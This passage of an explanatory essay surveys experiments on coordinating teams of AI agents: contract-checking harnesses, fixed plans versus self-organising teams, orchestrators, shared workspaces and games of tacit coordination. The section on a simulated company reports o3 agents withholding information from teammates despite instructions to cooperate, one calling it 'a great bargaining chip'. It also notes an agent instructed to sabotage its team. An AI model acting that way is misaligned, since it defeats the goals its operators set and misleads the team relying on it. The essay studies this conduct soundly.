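The larger set had 469 tasks because Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the original 652. They found that some tests required things the instructions never mentioned. In one case, the instructions named an option "compress" and the tests called it "compression". Such faults lower the scores of single agents as well as pairs, so they probably don't explain the gap between the two. Du and colleagues also tested their own system, Relic, in which two agents turn repeated problems into rules that software then applies. The 79.1% they report for Relic calls for more caution,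 because they decided which tasks to exclude while running it, and it had failed 123 of the excluded tasks and passed only 21.

### Checking work against recorded promises

If agents often fail to do what they said, the software that runs them, called a harness, can compare their work with their promises. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that does this for teams of coding agents. A leader divides a program into modules and assigns them to workers. The workers cannot send each other ordinary messages and can only file two kinds of record: findings about the code, and contracts that state how other modules can use the worker's module. The harness acts on these records.

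Suppose A is writing a module that B's module will use.

1. A files a contract that gives the names of its functions, what information they need and what they return.
2. The harness creates empty placeholder functions with those names, so that B can start writing code that uses them.
3. When A submits its module, the harness compares the code with the contract. If it can prove a mismatch, it rejects the module and tells A what is wrong.
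4. If A changes the contract, the harness notifies B and doesn't let B finish until it has read the new version.

The third step catches broken commitments, and the fourth keeps B from missing a change of plan. The fourth step resembles Cohen and Levesque's duty to inform, but it doesn't depend on A remembering to tell B. Similarly, the harness automatically delivers findings when a worker opens the code they concern.

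Xue and colleagues tested the protocol with five models on three sets of tasks that required building a whole program. They compared it with a single agent, a team that used free-form messages, and a team whose manager merged separate pieces of work. Programs built with the protocol passed an average of 52% of hidden tests, compared with 47% for a single agent. In relative terms, the protocol's result was 8.5% higher than that of the team with a merging manager and 28.2% higher than that of the team with messages, which implies that the latter passed about 41%. The protocol was also 16.5% faster than the team with messages, but it used 46% more tokens, the units of text that a model produces, than a single agent did.

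The protocol's advantage over a single agent varied. On one set of 104 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.68 with the protocol, 0.65 alone and 0.51 in a team that exchanged messages. On another set, it scored 0.70 with the protocol and 0.71 alone. In a separate run with Opus 4.6, a single agent did best on the easy tasks and the protocol did best on the hard ones.

Workers often broke contracts even though they had nothing to gain from doing so. In the runs with Opus 4.6 on the 104 tasks, the harness rejected 16% of submissions, and at least one worker broke a contract in 54% of tasks. According to the researchers' language-model analysis of the team with messages, the team used 22% of its tokens to rewrite code because of incompatible decisions, and another 27% to find out things that a teammate already knew.

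These results don't show how much the checking itself contributed, because the protocol also required agents to share findings and eliminated free-form messages. Xue and colleagues don't give a separate score for contract checking, but they do report that adding contracts to a team that already shared findings reduced its token use by 13%. The results also don't show that a protocol can replace a director, because a leader had already divided the work.

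Du and colleagues compared written rules with rules that software applies more directly. They gave rules from an earlier project to new teams of agents. Teams without the rules passed 25.4% of tests, teams that received them as text passed 34.6%, and teams whose software also applied them passed 41.2%. The gain from applying the rules was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6), so it could be small. The software also used the rules to set priorities and assign responsibilities, so not all of the gain came from checking work.

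#### What a contract check can miss

The harness checks how modules fit together but not whether they work. If A promises a function that returns a list in alphabetical order, and the function returns it in random order, the harness still passes it. The harness doesn't compare default values either, so it would have missed the mistake about "CA" and "ca" in CooperBench. The workers have to write tests to catch these errors.

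The harness also can check only what someone has recorded. If A assumes all prices are in dollars and B assumes euros, but neither writes down their assumption, both can keep their contracts and still produce a program that gives wrong answers.

### Verification and the sword

Hobbes wanted a sovereign so that people could rely on each other's covenants, because the threat of a penalty gives people a reason to keep them. Verification can also give an agent assurance about its partner, by showing what the partner has done.

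Suppose a program is worth 10 if B's part works as promised and nothing if it doesn't. If A writes B's part himself, he does it less well and the program is worth 6. If B keeps such promises 70% of the time, relying on him gives an average of 7. If A can check B's part, which reduces the value by 1, and write it himself when it fails, the average is 7.8. Checking is the best choice when B's reliability is between 25% and 83%. Below that range, A should write the part himself from the start, and above it he should trust B without checking.

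If B already cares about the result as much as A does, a fine would not make his mistakes less likely. Hobbes's remedy, an authority with the power to punish, addresses bad faith, but the coding agents mostly broke their promises for other reasons.

The harness has some power over the workers, since it can reject their modules and stop them from finishing. It uses this power to keep faulty work away from the other agents, without making anyone afraid. The workers, not the harness, choose the terms of the contracts, and can revise them if they turn out to be wrong.

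Verification alone does much less for agents whose interests conflict. A farmer who helps with his neighbour's harvest first can see the neighbour stay at home the following week, but by then he has already done his share of the work. He needs the neighbour to face a penalty for staying at home, or an arrangement that the neighbour can't back out of. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studied self-interested AI agents that traded and moved around a board. They cooperated better with contracts than with ordinary trading, and the most successful contracts were those that could be written as computer programs. Software can carry out such a contract whether or not the parties still want to keep it.

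Even agents who want the same result may disagree about whether one of them has kept a promise. Hobbes thought people in this position must accept a third party's decision. A contract checker can settle some of these disputes because it applies the same test to every agent and has no interests of its own. When it cannot determine whether the code matches the contract, it accepts the code, and the agents have to settle the question by testing the code or letting someone else decide.

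## Experiments on directed and self-organising teams of AI agents

Agents must know which parts of a job are theirs before they can keep promises about them. An orchestrator can divide the work as it proceeds, someone can fix a plan in advance, or the agents can choose their own tasks. Researchers have compared these arrangements in several experiments since late 2025, and some developers have described how they worked on large projects.

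### A fixed plan compared with free choice

The teams in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* had one to five members, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each job consisted of 20 small programming tasks, each to write one function in its own file. Some functions relied on others; for example, a function that calculates a variance needs one that calculates a mean. In the most parallel jobs, 18 functions were independent of one another, while in the most serial jobs 16 formed a single chain.

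Tasks that must be done in sequence limit how much time a team can save, however well it coordinates. If s agents can share a fraction p of the work and the rest has to happen in sequence, Amdahl's law says the team can finish at most 1/((1−p) + p/s) times as fast as one agent. Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one when p is 90%, 1.7 times when it is 50% and 1.2 times when it is 20%.

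In the first experiment, a script assigned every task before the agents started. It gave each chain of dependent functions to one agent and distributed the rest among the agents in turn. In the second, the agents claimed tasks from a list and messaged their teammates. The table gives the median results.

| | Tasks assigned in advance | Tasks chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
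| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Average agent's wait for the slowest one, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

At 0.88 times the speed, a self-organising team took about 14% longer than a single agent working alone. The researchers found three kinds of conflict in these teams, none of which arose when the script had assigned the tasks:

- Two or more agents edited the same file at once and overwrote each other's work.
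- An agent replaced a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.
- An agent tried to write a function before a teammate had finished another function that it relied on.

In the first round of one run, all three members of a Gemini team claimed the same task, a function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. The agents had chosen simultaneously from the same list, so none could see the others' claims. Like the identical robots at the charging bays, they had no way to break the tie.

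The self-organising teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. One member of a four-agent Claude team announced 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked and standing by. These teams waited less for slow members, because a fast agent could pick up tasks that a slower one had not reached, but this saved too little time to make up for the conflicts.

The comparison may understate how badly free choice worked. The researchers repeated runs that hit the round limit, up to twice, and excluded those that still failed. Only self-organising teams needed repeats, and 60 of the 91 repeats were with GPT-5.2.

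The paper calls the pre-assigned teams centralised, but no agent directed them. The script was given every dependency before the work began and did nothing afterwards, so it could not move a task away from an agent that had fallen behind. A director who had to discover how the parts fitted together, give out the tasks and read reports would spend time and effort that the script did not. The experiment supports dividing the work in advance when somebody already knows its structure, but it doesn't test whether a team needs someone to make decisions during the work.

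Even with a good plan, a team was not worthwhile on every job. On the most serial jobs, pre-assigned teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

### An orchestrator, a group of peers and a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did test teams with an agent in charge. Their 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each of which combines one of nine models, one of six sets of tasks and one of five arrangements:

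- **Single agent.** One agent does everything.
- **Independent agents.** Several agents work without communicating, and software joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- **Orchestrator.** One agent divides the task, monitors the others, checks their results and combines them.
- **Peers.** The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, but they can also talk to one another.

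Every arrangement had the same total reasoning budget, so each member of a team had less than an agent working alone. This meant a team could not do better simply by using more computing power. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models, for five of the six sets.

| Tasks | Single agent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
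| Office work | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Orchestrated teams had the largest gain over a single agent, performing 80.8% better on financial analysis. Independent agents had the largest loss, performing 70.0% worse on planning, with a success rate of 17.0% compared with the single agent's 56.8%. The kind of task made much more difference than whether a team had an orchestrator. Orchestrated teams and teams of peers both did better than a single agent on financial analysis and much worse on planning.

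Financial analysis divides easily into separate jobs. In one run, one agent studied news and regulation, a second read company filings and a third assessed the effects on the business, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The planning tasks had much less work to divide. To make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check which materials were available and a third to do the crafting. Only the crafting needed a separate agent, and the team's messages used up part of its reasoning budget.

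Kim and colleagues report average success rates of 46.3% for orchestrated teams, 47.7% for peers and 46.6% for single agents. The peers' lead of 1.4 percentage points over orchestrated teams is too small to recommend them, and it doesn't favour using an orchestrator either. Unlike the self-organising programmers, who each claimed separate parts of a task, these peers debated it together.

Some results do support having someone in charge. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashes over who would do what, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in teams led by an orchestrator and 3.2% in teams of peers. The rate was 12.4% in hybrid teams, whose members had to both follow an orchestrator and deal with each other.

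The orchestrator did not need to be the most capable member. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on web research, strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. A team of Claude models scored 42% when a weaker model directed stronger ones, compared with 32% when every model was strong. However, orchestrated teams of OpenAI or Google models did worse when they mixed strong and weak models.

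#### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues also estimate error amplification, the extra work caused by errors as they spread through a team. It was set at 1 for a single agent, and was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for orchestrated teams. A reader might conclude from these two results alone that teams need a director.

But the independent agents lacked both the communication and the director that the orchestrated teams had. Peer teams communicate without a director and had a figure of 7.8, so communication among equals achieved nearly three-quarters of the reduction from 17.2 to 4.4. The remaining difference may come from the orchestrator checking work before passing it on, which a reviewer with no power to give orders could also do.

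Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the figure also doesn't mean that independent agents got 17 times as many answers wrong. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for their other measurements, error amplification no longer had a statistically significant relationship with success. Peers amplified errors more than orchestrated teams did but still completed slightly more tasks.

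#### How well the results predict new cases

The researchers fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's ability, the task's features and several measures of coordination. On configurations held back from the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373, where 1 would be perfect). A much simpler formula using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little. The full formula was better at ranking the arrangements, and it picked the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations.

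Kim and colleagues consider their most reliable finding to be that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can complete more than about 45% of the tasks. Their strictest statistical test confirms only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well, not that the benefit of adding agents shrinks on such tasks. The 45% rule fit 94% of the 16 combinations of model and task set that they checked on software repair and command-line work, but it has exceptions. Teams of peers did better than single agents at office work, where single agents already completed 62.9% of the tasks. Orchestrated teams did worse than single agents on the command-line tasks, completing 27.8% against 34.4%, even though the single agents were below the 45% threshold.

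### Whether teams defer to their best member

A team can discuss a problem and still fail to use what one member knows. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had a team of four models of equal status discuss a problem for four rounds, then took a majority vote as the team's answer. They tested whether the team did as well as its best member would have done alone.

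In Lost at Sea, a test from research on human teams, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness to survivors of a fire on a yacht. The researchers made one agent the only expert by giving it the reasoning behind the US Coast Guard's ranking. They then compared the expert alone with a team that knew who the expert was and a team that did not. Naming the expert helped only modestly, and the team still did substantially worse than the expert alone, so difficulty in finding the expert explains only part of the gap.

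Pappu and colleagues found the same pattern on difficult questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge, where different models happened to be good at different questions. They measured each team's shortfall from its best member's score, as a percentage of that score. If the best member gets 80% right and the team gets 60%, the shortfall is 25%. Across five sets of questions, the shortfall ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. When the researchers told the team who the expert was, they used software to find the wording most likely to make the others listen, so a badly phrased instruction probably doesn't explain the result.

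The transcripts show the agents looking for a middle position between the expert's view and everyone else's. This does more harm in larger teams, where the expert's view counts for less. Suppose an item belongs in first place and the expert puts it there, but three teammates put it ninth. The average is seventh place. With seven such teammates, it is eighth. Teams that compromised more also scored lower, and larger teams did worse than smaller ones.

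These agents had the same goal, could talk freely, and knew whose judgment was best. Yet they did not treat the expert as a theoretical authority, someone whose judgment they should defer to as a patient defers to a doctor's. A director could tell them to use the expert's answer, but a rule that the named expert decides would have the same effect. Pappu and colleagues tested neither remedy, and both require somebody to know who the expert is. In this experiment, the researchers had made sure the agents knew.

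Compromise has an advantage when a member cannot be trusted. Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the work, and the team's results were hardly worse. A team that defers to its expert would give such an agent complete control if it mistook the agent for the expert. Suppose a real expert is right 90% of the time, a saboteur is never right, and a team that compromises is right 70% of the time with either one as a member. Deferring is better only if the supposed expert has less than about a 22% chance of being a saboteur.

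The experiment gives stronger evidence about discussion than about the latest models. The survival tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models from 2024, and the strongest models used on the other questions were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### A shared workspace in place of an orchestrator

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which the team added after first publishing the work in June 2026. Their system, DeLM, gives the agents a list of tasks and a shared record of findings instead of an orchestrator.

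1. The first agent to start reserves part of the job for itself and lists other parts for its teammates. If it stops before doing so, the next agent takes over this role.
2. Each agent claims an item from the list. The first claim wins, and no agent can hold more than one unfinished item.
3. Agents publish short notes on what they have found, including approaches that failed. They can attach files for others to copy.
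4. Any agent can add an item to the list. An agent that finds a mistake in a teammate's result publishes a new note about it and leaves the old one in place.
5. Each agent puts together a complete solution of its own and submits it.

Each DeLM agent submits its own solution, so strictly speaking the agents have similar goals rather than a shared one. But they have no reason to obstruct one another, because one agent's success does not harm the others.

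Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with the coding programs Codex and Claude Code, which they ran both as single agents and with subagents under a main agent. They used ten long command-line tasks and ten long software tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions, averaged over three runs.

| | Command line, GPT-6 Astra | Command line, Opus 5.5 | Software, GPT-6 Astra | Software, Opus 5.5 |
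|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.7 | 81.7 | 88.3 | 71.7 |
| Main agent with subagents | 71.7 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 50.0 |
| Two DeLM agents | 85.0 | 93.3 | 98.3 | 88.3 |
| Four DeLM agents | 81.7 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 90.8 |

Two DeLM agents were also faster, averaging 65 minutes on the command-line tasks with Opus 5.5, compared with 131 for one agent and 139 for a main agent with subagents. A main agent can lose time waiting for reports. In one run, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents, which could not see one another's progress until the main agent passed it on.

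The lowest score in the table is partly due to a time limit in Claude Code. When Opus 5.5 used subagents on the software tasks, most of its failed runs ended with an empty submission or ran out of time. Often the main agent was delaying its final version while it waited for subagents, which Claude Code shuts down after ten minutes of continuous waiting. A longer limit might have raised the score even with the same agent in charge.

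The results also call for caution because Mao and colleagues designed the system they were testing and chose tasks that had taken a single agent a long time, where dividing the work is most likely to help. Some results also varied widely between runs. On the command-line tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the standard deviation was about 12 points for the single agent and 13 for the two DeLM agents, which is as large as the difference between their averages. The results with Opus 5.5 varied less.

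On a standard set of software repairs, the cheaper model Gemini 3 Flash solved 63.7% with two DeLM agents and 55.3% with an orchestrated system that cost the same per task. Kim and colleagues found that every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent on repairs from the same set. The peer agents in their study debated in rounds, whereas DeLM agents could use a teammate's finding as soon as it appeared, so how peers communicate may matter more than the fact that they are peers.

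#### Which parts of the system helped

Mao and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the two-agent system and repeated the command-line tasks. The table shows the team's speed relative to a single agent's.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Direct messages instead of a shared record | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Agents publish only finished work | 0.98 | 0.93 |
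| Agents can't see what the others are doing | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Seeing what other agents were doing made the biggest difference to speed. In a task about designing an optical device, two agents began to adjust the same five measurements. One noticed the other's claim, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design. The three Gemini agents that all claimed one task could not avoid the overlap this way, because they had chosen at the same time.

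The missing features explain much less of the gain in accuracy. Removing any one of them lowered the score by at most 3.3 points, so even the reduced teams beat the single agent by at least eight points. The extra accuracy may come from the features that remained, or from DeLM's instructions to its agents about checking their work.

DeLM has no director once the work is under way, but it still involves authority in the broad sense. An agent has to leave a task alone if another claimed it first, however it rates the other's abilities. The first agent also acts briefly as a director when it proposes how to split the job. The rule for replacing this first agent resembles the way a Raft cluster replaces a leader that has stopped sending messages.

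### What developers found on large projects

Developers have tried both directed and self-organising teams on projects far bigger than these tests. Their accounts show what goes wrong, but they are not controlled comparisons, because nobody built the same product with both kinds of team. Companies also have more reason to describe projects that ended well.

In Anthropic's research product, the lead agent assigned the work. Early versions of it gave subagents vague instructions and sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, so the engineers added rules for matching the number of subagents to the question. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the team of agents did about 90% better than a single agent on the company's own tests, but that such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The benefit of direction is therefore hard to separate from the benefit of doing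 more work. The lead agent had to wait for each group of subagents to finish, as Claude Code's main agent did in Mao and colleagues' tests.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a project in which 16 copies of Claude worked without an orchestrator to write a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent chose its own tasks and claimed them by adding files to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the system for merging their files made the second one choose again. This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It broke down when the agents tried to compile Linux, a very large program that counted as one task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes.

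Carlini divided the debugging among the agents without appointing a director. He used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files and the agents' compiler for a random selection. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those files, so different agents could look for different bugs at the same time. In nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, the agents produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build Linux. A person still set the goal, wrote the rule for claiming tasks and redesigned the tests when the agents got stuck.

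Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, published an account in January 2026 of how it tried to coordinate agents of equal status. The agents first coordinated through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents achieved about as much as two or three. Cursor then let agents change the file without locking it, but rejected a change if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for difficult tasks.

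Cursor next divided the agents into planners, which studied the program and created tasks, and workers, which completed them without coordinating with each other. Another agent judged at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this arrangement, agents worked for about a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor also tried having one agent combine the other agents' work and resolve conflicts, but removed this role because it caused delays and the workers could resolve the conflicts themselves.

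The two projects used similar rules for claiming tasks but got very different results. One likely reason is that Carlini's tests already divided most of the job into small problems with clear answers. An agent could pick any failing test and know when it had succeeded. Building a browser from scratch requires someone to decide how to divide the work, and Cursor's agents left that decision to each other until planners took it over.

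### Which tasks suit which arrangement

The results fit together better when sorted by the kind of task than by whether a team had a director.

| Feature of the task | Arrangement that has worked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each step depends on the one before | A single agent | Minecraft planning; the serial programming jobs |
| Separate parts, known in advance | A fixed plan | The parallel programming jobs |
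| Several lines of enquiry to combine at the end | An orchestrator or peers | Financial analysis |
| Long work whose parts affect one another | Agents that claim tasks and see each other's progress | DeLM |
| Many small problems with clear tests | Agents that claim tasks, without an orchestrator | The C compiler |
| A large project that nobody has yet divided | Planners who create tasks for workers | Cursor's browser |

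The first three rows are based on controlled experiments, the fourth on one group's tests of its own system, and the last two on single projects. CooperBench adds a case that favours a leader, since the GPT-5.5 team with a leader did much better than the pair of equals.

Free choice slowed teams down in the 20-task jobs but was part of the faster system in DeLM. Task length may explain some of this difference, because the time spent claiming a task matters more when the task is short. Suppose agents A and B have ten tasks to do, and A needs one minute for each while B needs two. If a plan gives them five each, the job takes ten minutes, and A is idle for the last five. If they claim tasks as they go, A does seven and B does three, and they finish in seven minutes. But if claiming a task and telling the other agent takes half a minute, the job takes ten minutes again.

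The functions in the 20-task jobs were short, so claiming tasks and sending messages made up a large part of the work. The DeLM tasks had taken a single agent at least ten minutes and often much longer, so half a minute spent on a claim would have mattered far less. The time an orchestrator spends giving instructions and reading reports must also be weighed against the length of the tasks. That time is worth spending mainly when the agents cannot see for themselves what needs doing next.

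## Where comparisons with human groups fail for software agents

The philosophers who wrote about authority assumed that people know what they want, that they have separate minds, that they cannot read each other's minds, and that threats can influence anyone who cares about their own life or property. All four assumptions can fail for software agents, which changes what these agents need besides a common goal.

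### Whether agents pursue the goal in their instructions

A rescuer who wants to find a missing child knows that he wants this, but a designer who instructs a software agent to help its team can learn only from the agent's behaviour whether it will. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents follow such instructions in a simulated company where they lost nothing by helping. Each team had ten agents running the same model, all instructed to maximise the system's overall revenue and cooperate with the others.

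The agents held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory listed who held what. In each of 20 rounds, an agent could ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it liked, at no cost. It kept a copy of anything it sent. A finished task earned $10,000, which a revenue board credited to the agent that submitted it. Helping another agent therefore did not change the helper's own total on the board.

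The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A script that followed this policy finished 204 tasks on average. An agent usually asks in one round and submits in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or about 200 in 20 rounds. Teams running Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 79% as many tasks as the script, and teams running OpenAI's o3-mini finished 50%. Teams running o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, finished only 17%.

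A team could fall short because its agents would not share information, or because they asked for the wrong things and forgot to submit. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one setup, software made all the useful requests, so a low score suggested that agents were not replying. In the other, a low score suggested that agents were bad at asking or submitting, because software answered every request truthfully. The table shows tasks finished as a percentage of the script's total.

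| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

The o3 agents could evidently ask and submit, because they did almost perfectly once software supplied the replies. Making their requests perfect did not help, so their main problem was not sending each other what they had. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared readily but were bad at asking.

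The method works less well for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini. Both did worse with automated requests than with their own, although perfect requests should not harm a team that is merely reluctant to reply. The o3-mini agents answered 95% of requests in the ordinary runs but 77% when the requests were automated. Automation must have changed their behaviour in some other way, perhaps by giving them more messages than they could handle, so it may be wrong to call o3-mini unwilling.

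The evidence against o3 is stronger. Agents wrote private notes in each round, and 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the company had no market and nothing to bargain for. The notes here match what the agents did, though such notes may not reveal what caused an agent's behaviour.

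Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first spelled out the best policy as three rules: request what you need, send what others request, and submit at once. This doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information. This raised GPT-5-mini's output by 75% and nearly tripled o3's, from 34 tasks to 100. Neither remedy made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Hiding the revenue board, the public notices and the agents' own earlier notes all together also raised o3's output by 22% and GPT-5-mini's by 49%, so some agents may have treated the board as a contest.

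An agent that wanted to maximize the team's earnings, and saw how to, would need no bonus for helping. The o3 agents, however, responded to payment much as Hobbes's farmers would respond to a fine. Giving every member of a team the same instruction therefore isn't enough to make an argument about agents with a shared objective apply to that team. If the members pursue their own revenue instead, incentives become useful again.

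The designer of a team of software agents can replace every member, which is rarely possible in a human group. A team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents finished 161 tasks with no rules or bonuses, far more than o3 agents did with either. Designers can also find the fault more easily, because they can rerun the team five times with half of its behaviour automated, which nobody can do with a human committee. The eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested date from 2025, and newer ones may share more freely. Across the eight, general ability had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

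### Whether copies of one model think alike

Hobbes wrote that bees and ants agree by nature, and copies of one model might seem similar. If two agents have the same mind, each could predict the other's actions from what it would do itself.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made an argument of this kind in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He held that if two players are perfectly rational and both know it, they will reach the same answer to the same problem, so each can ignore every outcome in which they act differently. In the lake game, either both fishers hold back and get 2 each, or both overfish and get 1 each, so they should hold back. Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

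Most game theorists reject the argument in the lake game, because A's choice doesn't cause B's, and A gains by overfishing whatever B does. Hofstadter also found that people did not reason as the argument suggests. He asked 20 friends to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and applied each person's choice against the other 19. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors would get $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

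The argument is much easier to accept when the players share an objective. If Whiff and Poof are sure to do the same thing, they get 10 by pushing and 6 by not pushing. They don't have to be very similar. Suppose Poof will match Whiff's choice with probability q, whatever Whiff chooses. Whiff expects 10q from pushing and 6q from not pushing, so pushing is better whenever q is above zero. In the lake game, a fisher who reasoned this way would expect 2q from holding back and 3 − 2q from overfishing, so he should hold back only if q is above 75%.

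But superrationality does not help agents divide work. In the two-job case, both good outcomes require the agents to choose differently, which superrationality rules out. Hofstadter gave a similar example in which 20 people can win a prize only if exactly one of them sends a telegram. If they all follow the same rule, the best is to send one with probability 1/20, which succeeds only 38% of the time.

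#### The same mind in different situations

Two copies of a program will do the same thing if they receive the same input and use no random numbers, so Hofstadter's premise can be literally true of software. But agents on a team seldom receive the same input. One may have read 50 messages that the other has not seen, or their instructions may give them different roles. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. An agent therefore has to predict what its copy will do in a different situation, which is harder than knowing what it would do in its own.

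*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tests this with a game called Cat and Dog. Alice and Bob are on opposite sides of a wall, and Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She has four options:

- end the game for a joint reward of 1
- remove the wall, at a joint cost of 5
- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free
- leave the light off, for free

Bob can then name the animal, which gives them 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess, which gives them 0.5.

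If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal, so they get 5 for certain. They could get 10 by using the light, but only if both know what it means. "On" could mean a cat or a dog, and neither meaning is a clear focal point. If Bob always guesses, a wrong guess loses 10, and he understands Alice's signal with probability r, then using the light is worth 20r − 10 on average. That is more than 5 only if r is above 75%, so strangers should remove the wall.

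The researchers told the models that they had to play well with independently developed partners, but many used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but decided that "on" would usually stand for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 decided that "on" would naturally mean a dog, as a sort of warning. Neither model had any evidence that its partner would agree.

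Gemini 3 Pro was at least consistent, so it coordinated well with copies of itself. Other models had no stable convention to share. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, in the role of Alice, turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall.

The researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself, and several models played worse. This information should have helped a model get 10 if it had a settled idea of which meaning was natural. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases but now did so in about 5%, otherwise turning on the light for both animals. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall over 95% of the time but now did so about half the time. The models behaved as if a copy would understand them,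 but had not worked out what a copy would do as Bob.

Copies can disagree even when they write out their plans in full. In another version, models wrote programs that specified how both Alice and Bob should play. Programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.2 when one program played both roles, but −7.5 when one program played Alice and another played Bob. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two different programs by the same model scored almost as well together as one program playing both roles. Only three pairs were tested per model. Many programs relied on alphabetical order, which matches "cat" with "off" because "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on". Others matched "cat" with "on". Alphabetical order is also unreliable because it depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

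Results for newer models are mixed. The table shows how often each removed the wall when playing Alice, depending on how much it reasoned first.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made all three more cautious, Claude Opus 5 by far the most. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning also made the small model GPT-5 mini worse, because the model more often imagined a convention that its partner did not share. These percentages describe only Alice's choice. A model that uses the light can still do well with a partner that interprets the light the same way.

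#### Shared written principles

In another experiment from the same study, every agent received a short text of general principles. The agents were to avoid any signal that they could replace with an equivalent one, and any division of roles that the players could swap. Four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played Cat and Dog in all 16 pairings, with five games for each. The pairs averaged 3.3 without the principles, but with them every pair removed the wall and scored 5 in every game. Examples of good play from other games helped less, giving an average of 4.3.

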